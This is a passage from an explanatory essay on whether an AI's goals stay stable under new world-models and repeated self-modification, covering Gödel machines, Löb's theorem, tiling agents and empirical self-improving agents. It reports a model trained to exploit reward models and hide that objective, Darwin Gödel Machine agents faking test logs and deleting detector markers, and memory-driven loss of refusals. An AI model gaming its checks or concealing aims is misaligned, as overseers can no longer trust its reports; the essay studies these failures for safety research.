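| "full" | Drawing from a full store leaves it empty | 1 |
| "empty" | Drawing from a half-full store produces no warm air | 0 |

Both rows label the full store "full" and the empty store "empty", and each leads to one mistake. The other six ways of labelling the three states all lead to more. Counting mistakes therefore doesn't determine which of the two rows the program chooses, but the choice affects what it does next. If it can have either a half-full store or an even chance of a full or an empty one, it will take the half-full store if it values that store at 1 and gamble if it values it at 0.

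De Blanc's method is finer than this because a new state can correspond to several old ones with different probabilities, which would allow a value between 0 and 1. But any method needs a rule for measuring similarity, and different rules can give different values. If the designers wrote the rule into the first-day code, a reader can work out what the aim would become under any given new model, but not which new model the program will discover.

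Matching behaviour also works only for things with effects the AI can observe. A soul in heaven has none, so every translation of that part of the goal fits the AI's observations equally well.

Tegmark concludes that, of the goals people can now program, only those expressed purely in physical quantities, such as energy or entropy, are guaranteed to stay well defined. He sees no reason to expect that any of them would be good for people. But even these goals aren't guaranteed to stay well defined. In the 1780s many scientists thought that heat was a weightless fluid called caloric, so keeping as much caloric as possible in a greenhouse would have looked like a goal expressed in physical quantities. That goal would have stopped being well defined when the caloric theory was abandoned, while "keep the greenhouse above 15 degrees" would have kept its meaning, because people had defined temperature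 by what thermometers do and thermometers went on working.

Tying an aim to a measurement protects it from changes in theory, but it creates the problem of the big green button, because the program can achieve the aim by manipulating the measurement. A program that aims for a thermometer to read more than 15 can just warm the thermometer. Aiming to warm the air around the plants avoids this, but the program then needs a theory of what air and plants are, and it may have to translate the aim when that theory changes. Designers can reduce the need for translation by stating aims in the terms people use for what they want. Someone who wants healthy tomatoes wants them whatever atoms turn out to consist of, so the aim can stay the same as long as the new theory still recognizes tomatoes.

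Another possibility is to let aims change but try to control how they change. In *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, Goertzel (2024) considers moderated goal change as an alternative to stability for systems that upgrade their software and hardware in ways their earlier versions would not have foreseen. A limit on each change is less useful for prediction than an invariant because the changes can add up. If every upgrade may increase the weight the greenhouse program gives to fuel costs by at most 1 per cent, the weight could be about 2.7 times its original value after a hundred upgrades.

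### Aims in trained networks

These arguments are easier to apply when a reader can find the aim in the code. In a comment on the 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, Legg warned that people who tried to solve friendliness without a concrete design for a general AI would probably miss important things. In the systems companies have since built, training produces billions of weights, with no aim written among them. Yudkowsky did not expect his approach to work on every system. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), he had little hope of handing safety results to an arbitrary project shortly before it finished a dangerous AI. In his view, its developers would need to have worked with enough concern for safety from the start.

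Training can produce the wrong aim because different aims can fit the same examples. In 2001 Hibbard proposed training simple machines to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then using what they learned as the basic values of more powerful machines. Yudkowsky objected that a network trained on smiling faces might respond just as strongly to a tiny picture of one. While the machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it behaves as its designers wanted. If it later learns to build things molecule by molecule, it might fill the galaxy with microscopic smiling faces. The new physical ability would reveal the aim it had all along. Hibbard replied that the objection does not apply to reinforcement learning (training by reward) in general. He had also replaced the proposal with one in which people's expressions of agreement reinforce the machine's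 recognition of happiness.

Tegmark gives an example from evolution, which gave people simple preferences that usually led them to leave descendants. A liking for sweet food helped our ancestors avoid starvation, but it harms many people now that sugar is cheap. Someone who studied those ancestors in their own surroundings could easily have concluded that they wanted nourishment, and would have learned that they wanted sweetness only once cheap sugar arrived.

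Someone who has a model's weights may be able to identify its aims better than someone who only watches its behavior. Samuel Marks, Johannes Treutlein and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested this in 2025. They trained a language model to exploit supposed flaws in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training. For example, it learned to add chocolate to recipes where chocolate did not belong. They also trained it not to reveal this objective, then asked four teams to investigate the model without telling them what the objective was. All three teams that had the weights and the training data found the objective, while the fourth, which could only converse with the model, failed to find it.

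The result shows that access to a network's weights and training data can reveal an aim that conversation does not. It doesn't show that the weights alone are enough, because the successful teams could also search the training data. The researchers had also planted the objective, so they knew it existed and could tell when a team had found it. With an ordinary model, an investigator who finds no hidden aim can't tell whether none exists or the search missed it.

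Other researchers at Anthropic traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. When it wrote a rhyming couplet, it had often chosen a rhyming word before it began the second line. The researchers could make the line end differently by changing the internal activity that represented the word. This is good evidence that people can sometimes read a short-term plan inside a network and confirm the reading by experiment. But the researchers estimated that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and a plan for one line of verse is far simpler than an aim that lasts for years.

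These experiments used models much less capable than the agents in OpenAI's hacking test of July 2026. METR concluded from records of what those agents did and wrote that they had mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked, but nobody had identified that motive from their weights before the test.

Even with a good method for reading weights, a predictor would still have to think of the right questions. The weights of a network that recognises smiles already determine how it will respond to a microscopic plastic face, and anyone can find out by showing it a picture of one. But the designers will run that test only if they realise that the machine might one day make such faces. If the machine later trains a replacement network, they will have to repeat their tests on the new weights.

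## Whether guarantees survive repeated self-modification

Repeating the tests is manageable if the program rarely rewrites itself. But a program that rewrites itself once an hour has nearly nine thousand successors a year, too many to spend a week testing each one. The alternative is to give the program a rule for approving its own rewrites and check at the start whether that rule can fail. Gumbau Mezquita's theorem shows that no procedure can judge every possible rewrite correctly, but the rule doesn't need to if it is allowed to reject some good rewrites.

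### The Gödel machine

*Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) gives the strictest rule for self-modification that anyone has worked out in detail. The program it describes may rewrite any part of itself, but only after proving that the rewrite is worth making. The program starts with two parts that run alongside each other. One does the job and can be any ordinary learning program. The other, the proof searcher, searches for improvements to the whole program, including the proof searcher.

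The searcher reasons from axioms that the designers write into the first version. For the greenhouse, these would describe how the laptop's processor carries out each instruction, what code the laptop starts with, the penalty or reward for each action, how the surroundings may respond, and the goal, expressed as a utility function *u*. They would also include the usual axioms of arithmetic and probability. One of Schmidhuber's sample axioms states that a 64-bit register holding the position of the next instruction goes up by one each cycle, unless it is full or another bit signals a jump. The axioms about the surroundings can be much vaguer, and might specify only that the weather follows one of a large set of probability distributions.

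The searcher looks for proofs by running short programs called proof techniques, whose instructions can copy out an axiom or apply a rule of inference but can't write an invalid line. It gives each technique *w* a probability P(*w*), which is smaller for longer techniques. In phase *i*, it runs every technique with a probability of at least 2⁻ⁱ for up to 2ⁱP(*w*) steps, then doubles the time for the next phase. If there are four equally likely instructions, a technique three instructions long has a probability of 1/64, so it gets one step in phase 6 and 1,024 steps in phase 16. If it needs 1,000 steps to finish a proof, it finishes in phase 16, when the whole search has taken at most about 131,000 steps.

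Schmidhuber proves that this method is as fast as the best technique, apart from a constant factor, which can be huge. The searcher may use more than 10²⁷ steps before it completes a technique that is 40 instructions long and needs the same 1,000 steps. He hopes the machine will reduce such factors by improving its searcher, but it must use its existing searcher to find the proof for that improvement.

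The proof that permits a rewrite must end in a statement of this form:

*u*[*s*(*t*₁) with switch = 1, Env(*t*₁)] > *u*[*s*(*t*₁) with switch = 0, Env(*t*₁)].

Here *s* is the machine's entire state, Env is the state of its surroundings, and *t*₁ is a particular time. The statement means that handing control to the new program at *t*₁ has a higher expected utility than keeping the current one. It includes a time because checking also takes time. If the searcher finds a proof at noon about switching at 12:05, a small routine makes sure that enough time remains, sets the switch, waits until 12:05, and hands control to the new program.

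Continuing with the current program includes any rewrite its searcher might find later, so a proof that switching is better also shows that this rewrite beats waiting for another one. Schmidhuber calls this global optimality. The term slightly overstates the result, since a far better program may exist that the searcher would never have found. The utility of switching covers the machine's whole remaining life, including any rewrites the new program makes later, so a change that saves fuel this week but ruins the searcher next month fails the test.

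The machine can even replace its utility function, but only if the new one is provably better by the standard of the old. Everitt (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, similarly found that the ability to self-modify does no harm to an agent that chooses actions by their expected value if and only if the agent anticipates the consequences of modification and judges the future by its current utility function.

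### What the axioms leave out

The optimality theorem assumes that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can be false. For example, an axiom that gives the greenhouse's heat loss becomes false once the workshop has cut holes in the wall, but it still doesn't contradict the other axioms. The searcher can then validly prove that a cheaper heating schedule will keep the plants warm, even though they will freeze under that schedule.

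A false axiom can also let the machine prove a contradiction. The searcher may add the current contents of memory, including sensor readings, to a proof as established facts. Suppose a wrong figure for the heat loss through a wall makes the axioms imply that the thermometer never reads below 15. If it now reads 12, the machine can prove both a statement and its negation. In ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so the searcher could then "prove" that it should switch to whatever program it was considering, however bad, and the safeguard would no longer work.

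Schmidhuber's partial answer is to use probabilistic axioms. A reading of 12 does not contradict an axiom that the thermometer will stay above 15 with a probability of 0.999. He considers a machine that reasons with probabilities the most realistic version, because all physical hardware makes errors. But then no theorem is certain, and each rewrite again has some chance of being a mistake.

The machine's use of new hardware also depends on its axioms. Schmidhuber sees no reason why it should not extend its own hardware. A machine with a hundred-year lifetime might prove that it should spend the first ten years building a faster computer, but the proof would need axioms about the materials and about how the finished computer will behave. The axioms might describe a rented server of a familiar type, but if a heat store works by an effect they leave out, the machine could never prove that a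 rewrite relying on it was useful.

Only rewrites need a proof, not ordinary actions, so this requirement may not protect against unknown physics. The part of the program that does the job acts from the first minute, and if it learns by trial and error, it may order the heat store because earlier orders turned out well. The workshop then cuts its holes, and the axioms about the wall become false even though the searcher has approved nothing.

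### Trusting a successor that reasons the same way

Schmidhuber argues that a proof about one rewrite covers all the later rewrites it leads to, so the machine needs no separate guarantee for them. Such a proof would cover them, but the machine may not be able to find one because of a difficulty that Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described in 2013.

Suppose today's greenhouse program takes an action only when it has proved that the action keeps the plants safe. It does its proofs in a formal system T, which includes arithmetic. It is considering a faster successor that would follow the same rule and use the same system. By Vinge's principle, today's program can't list everything the successor will do. From the successor's code, it can show the following:

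1. If the successor takes an action *b*, then T proves "if the successor does *b*, the plants stay safe".
2. Whatever T proves is true.
3. Therefore, if the successor takes an action *b*, the plants stay safe.

The argument fails at the second step because today's program accepts only what T proves, and T cannot prove that its own theorems are true. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that T proves □φ → φ, where □φ means "T proves φ", only if T proves φ itself (Löb's theorem).

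A formal system T can confirm that a proof of a statement φ would be trustworthy only if T already proves φ. The current program could approve its successor by proving that each action the successor might take is safe, but that would mean doing the successor's work in advance.

A short proof of Löb's theorem uses Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, by which a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. Suppose T proves □φ → φ, and we add to T the axiom that φ is false. The enlarged system can prove that T does not prove φ, since otherwise φ would be true. It can also prove that if T does not prove φ, adding "φ is false" to T cannot cause a contradiction. The enlarged system therefore proves its own consistency, so by Gödel's theorem it is inconsistent. Since adding "φ is false" to T leads to a contradiction, T proves φ.

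Giving the program the missing step as an assumption would be dangerous, because a program that fully trusts its successors can put off its goal forever. Suppose the goal is to have a cracked window pane replaced eventually, with no deadline. Today's version could order the new pane, or it could install a successor with the same goal and leave the job to tomorrow. If it may assume that the successor will act only on a sound proof that the pane gets replaced, it can conclude that waiting also meets the goal. Tomorrow's version reasons the same way, as does every version after it. Each has a proof that the pane will be replaced, but nobody ever replaces it. Yudkowsky named this the procrastination paradox.

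One remedy is for each generation to reason in a slightly weaker system than the last. T₁ is T plus the axioms that whatever T proves is true, T₂ adds the same for T₁, and so on. A program that reasons in T₁₀₀₀ can trust a successor that reasons in T₉₉₉. At one rewrite an hour, the levels run out after six weeks, and the last version can't approve a successor. Yudkowsky and Herreshoff also discuss a variant in which every generation keeps the same axioms, and an unspecified constant κ stands for the number of remaining levels. From a proof of a statement about κ, a program may conclude only the corresponding statement about κ − 1. The levels then never run out, but the program can never prove outright that its goal will always hold.

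The grower can still rely on a fixed proof checker that the program can't alter. She has to believe that T proves only truths, but she doesn't need T to prove this, so Löb's theorem doesn't stop her. The theorem becomes an obstacle when the program can replace the checker, because the program must then use its own reasoning to decide whether to trust its successor's.

How much this matters for real AI is disputed. A commenter on *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, the post that announced the result, objected that the model might be only one of 10¹⁰ roughly equally likely models of AI, with a tiny chance of being the relevant one. The post concedes that the paper is very far from how a realistic AI would work, and that its logic is a poor fit for most environments outside a computer chip. It defends the work by comparison with chess, arguing that a person who couldn't say how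 to play perfectly even with unlimited computing power would be confused about the game and would have no hope of building a program that plays well with limited power.

### Agents that have no reason to change

*Tiling agents*, a short reference entry, defines a tiling agent as one that can create similar or slightly better versions of itself, which can do the same in turn. The name comes from floor tiles, which repeat the same pattern. Stuart Armstrong noticed that Löb's theorem, an obstacle to tiling, does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but this does not prove that such agents tile.

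Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) sketch some first results on whether an agent would choose to modify itself in *Understanding Trust*. Their agents use updateless decision theory, under which an agent does what it would have wanted to commit to before it saw its present situation. In the simpler version, the agent chooses its whole policy at once, as a table that gives an action for every observation. For any policy that includes self-modification, there is another that produces the same outward behaviour without it. For example, instead of rewriting its code at noon so that the heater is off from one o'clock, the agent can leave the code alone and switch the heater off at one. If success depends only on outward behaviour, a condition they call fairness, both policies have the same expected utility, so the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself.

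Demski and colleagues are not satisfied with this theorem, because an agent that settles everything in one calculation has no later self to trust. In their second version, the agent chooses each action separately, so it can fail to coordinate with itself. They imagine an agent that has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first press erased in between. It earns $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for red both times, and nothing for a mixture. If it thinks the probability that its other self presses red is more than two-thirds, red has the higher expected payment, even though pressing green twice would earn more. They prove that this second kind of agent tiles if no such traps exist, but they call that a "bold and unjustifiable assumption" and replace it with others, one of which requires the agent to anticipate its own later best choices correctly.

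A follow-up, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, allows the agent to be wrong about those later choices by some amount ε. The error passes into the final result without growing, so the agent may gain up to ε by modifying itself. The obstacle disappears only if ε shrinks to zero as the agent learns, for every modification the agent could make.

The fairness assumption is hard to accept for the greenhouse. The search routine adopts new code mostly because it gives the same results with less computing, and under that assumption this saving has no value. The theorems also show only that the agent does not strictly prefer to change, so an indifferent agent might still rewrite itself.

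### How small errors add up

Nesov worried that slight flaws could accumulate over a long series of successors, and simple arithmetic shows when they do. If each rewrite has a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal mistake, independently of the others, the chance of surviving a billion rewrites is

(1 − 10⁻⁹)^(10⁹) ≈ 1/*e* ≈ 0.37.

At one rewrite an hour, a billion rewrites take more than 100,000 years. A program that rewrites itself every second gets there in 32.

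Now let the chance of a fatal mistake at the *k*-th rewrite be 10⁻⁹/*k*². The total risk over all rewrites, however many there are, is at most

10⁻⁹ × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + …) = 10⁻⁹ × π²/6 ≈ 1.6 × 10⁻⁹,

which is less than two in a billion for ever.

For a guarantee to survive repeated self-modification, the process of approving rewrites must keep getting more reliable. The thousandth rewrite can have at most a 10⁻¹⁵ probability of failure, and the millionth at most 10⁻²¹. Testing can't establish rates this low, because 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is below *p* requires about 3/*p* trials without a failure. The thousandth rewrite alone would need 3 × 10¹⁵ trials.

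Reducing failures from random memory faults takes little extra storage. If each copy of a bit has the same one-in-a-million chance of flipping as before, five voting copies fail about 300,000 times less often than three, which is enough to offset a several-hundredfold increase in the number of rewrites.

Perfect safety for all time is also more than anyone needs. If the chance of a fatal mistake at the *k*th rewrite is 10⁻⁹/*k*, the sum of these chances grows without limit, and if the mistakes are independent, one is certain to happen eventually. But the total risk over the first billion rewrites is only about two in a hundred million.

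A mistake shared by all rewrites adds risk only once, whereas independent mistakes add risk with every rewrite. Suppose a program approves rewrites by proof, its axioms have a 1 per cent chance of being false from the start, and there is no other risk. It then has a 99 per cent chance of staying safe, whether it makes ten rewrites or ten trillion. A program that approves rewrites by testing, with an independent risk of one in a billion per rewrite, starts out much safer. But after about ten million rewrites, its chance of having stayed safe falls below 99 per cent, and proof becomes the safer method.

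This advantage lasts only while the axioms stay the same. Every rented server, new tool or unfamiliar device adds assumptions to the world-model, any of which could independently be wrong. If each extension has a one-in-a-thousand chance of adding a false and fatal assumption, the program's chance of being safe falls to half after about 700 extensions, even if it makes no logical errors. To avoid this decline, it would have to rest its proofs on less and less of what it acquires or get better at checking new equipment each time.

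### A bound on what the program can learn

The guarantees so far concern harm. A program that rewrites how it learns could also lose the ability to learn reliably. *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) gives a condition for keeping that ability.

The VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis, measures a learning program's capacity. It is the largest number of cases for which the program's available rules can produce every possible pattern of answers. Suppose a program that controls a greenhouse heater can learn only rules of the form "heat below *x* degrees". For a single temperature reading, these rules can turn the heater on or off, depending on *x*. For two different readings, such as 10 and 15 degrees, no value of *x* turns the heater on at the higher one and off at the lower one, so the VC dimension is 1. Rules of the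 form "heat between *x* and *y* degrees" can produce every pattern for two readings. With three readings, they can't turn the heater on at the lowest and highest but off at the middle one, so their VC dimension is 2.

If the dimension is at most *K* and the program learns from *m* examples, its error rate will very probably be at most about √(*K*/*m*) above that of the best available rule, whatever the source of the examples. Halving this limit takes four times as many examples. The theorem is that a guarantee of this kind survives self-modification if and only if a single finite *K* limits the dimension of every set of rules the program can reach by rewriting itself. If no such *K* exists, no fixed number of examples is enough for every reachable version.

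The theorem assumes that the examples are drawn independently from a source that never changes, that a separate set of examples is available for checking, and that the program changes one aspect of its design at a time. It also assumes that the program makes a change only after proving that its utility will rise immediately, which is a more short-sighted rule than Schmidhuber's. A greenhouse that acquires a heat store breaks the first assumption, because last winter's readings were taken before the building changed.

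Wang and colleagues also prove that some programs are bound to destroy their own ability to learn. This result requires the additional assumption that the utility function rewards capacity for its own sake. A utility function without this reward may still permit unlimited growth, but the theorem doesn't imply that the program will grow.

Changing computers doesn't affect the guarantee as long as both machines can run the same programs and the set of rules stays the same. Moving to a machine with a fixed memory can ruin it. Rules of the form "heat if the number is above *k*", with any whole number *k*, have a VC dimension of only 1. But a machine with a limited number of internal states can't store every *k*, so for some sources it will keep making errors however many examples it gets. In this case, adding storage makes possible a guarantee that a machine with fixed memory can't have.

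One proposed safeguard accepts a rewrite only if it improves the score on the validation examples by more than a set margin and keeps the new version's capacity below a cap. With high probability, each accepted rewrite then lowers the true error rate by at least τ, which limits the number of rewrites. If the program starts with an error rate of 0.40, the best rule under the cap has an error rate of 0.30, and τ is 0.01, the program can accept at most ten rewrites.

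In one experiment, a program fitted artificial data with a formula that it could make more complicated, up to a polynomial of degree 30. It had 150 examples for training and 60 for checking, and its final error was measured on another 1,000 over five runs. The version with both gates had an error rate of 35.0 per cent. A version that accepted any increase in capacity as long as its fit to the training examples didn't get worse had an error rate of 40.9 per cent. Since 35 per cent of the labels had been flipped at random, the version with both gates did about as well as any rule could.

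The cap may not have produced this result. It was set at 31, and a polynomial of degree 30 in one variable has 31 coefficients. If the experiment counted capacity that way, the cap never rejected anything, and the result came entirely from the check on fresh examples. A second experiment left the set of rules unchanged and limited the length of training, which kept the difference between training and test error small. Both are small demonstrations, much simpler than an agent that rewrites its own software.

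The paper suggests a cap, *K*, that rises with the square root of the number of examples, *m*. This is less strict than its theorem and lets a program that keeps collecting data keep growing. With 10,000 examples and a cap of 100, √(*K*/*m*) is 0.1. With a million examples and a cap of 1,000, it is about 0.03. The gap keeps shrinking even as capacity grows without limit, because the data grow faster. But the program no longer has a single number of examples, known from the start, that will be enough for every later version.

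Large neural networks often do well with far more capacity than this theory recommends. Wang and colleagues reply that a program that expands hundreds of times accumulates a risk that one large network does not. They may be right, but their only direct evidence is the polynomial experiment.

### Agents that keep what scores well

The self-modifying agents that people have built don't rely on proofs. The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and colleagues introduced in 2025, is named after Schmidhuber's design but replaces the proof searcher with tests. It starts with a coding agent, a language model with a harness that lets it run commands and edit files. The agent studies records of its own failures, proposes an improvement, and edits the code of its harness, while the model's weights stay fixed. The system then scores the new agent on programming tasks and, if the agent can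 still edit code, adds it to an archive. Higher-scoring agents are more likely to be selected for further modification, but weaker ones stay available because modifying them sometimes produces good agents.

Over 80 rounds, the best score on SWE-bench, a set of real software faults to repair, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The improvements included better tools for viewing and editing files, and a procedure for making several attempts and choosing among them. A programmer can understand each change after reading it, but the starting code did not contain them.

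The tests also rewarded some agents for writing false records that made it look as if they had run tests and passed. When the researchers set this working system to reduce the behaviour, it showed the same problem as the big green button. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers that the detector relied on. That score satisfied the rule for keeping changes, although the false records remained.

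In experiments published in 2026, an agent's own score was only weakly related to how much its descendants improved. A search that evaluated each agent by the results of all its descendants reached a higher score with less than half the processor time. Unlike a test score, which measures a single version, Schmidhuber's criterion takes every later rewrite into account.

A score is also weak evidence about rare faults. A trial of 200 tasks has a 98% chance of missing a fault that occurs once in 10,000 tasks. Wang and colleagues point out that systems of this kind show gains on benchmarks without having to prove anything about their edits. The Darwin Gödel Machine's safety depended on running it in an isolated environment under human supervision.

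In 2025, Shuai Shao, Qihan Ren and colleagues looked directly for safety losses in self-modifying agents and called what they found misevolution. They compared agents before and after they changed themselves by training the model further, storing experiences in memory, making or adopting tools, or reorganising their workflow. All four kinds of change could reduce safety, though the changes were made for legitimate purposes, such as writing better code.

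In one experiment, a coding agent built up a memory of its earlier work, with no change to the model's weights. Its refusal rate on a set of requests for harmful code fell from 99.4 to 54.4 per cent, and the share for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. In another experiment, an automatic search for a better way of organising the work cut refusals from 46.3 to 6.3 per cent. In a simpler example, a customer-service agent whose records show that refunds earn good ratings begins to offer refunds to people who never asked for one.

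These figures compare only the start and end points, so they don't give a failure rate per rewrite for the arithmetic above. Still, the losses are far too large for any calculation that starts from a failure rate of one in a billion. The rule for keeping changes also didn't include the property that was lost. An instruction to treat memories only as a reference restored only some of the lost refusals.
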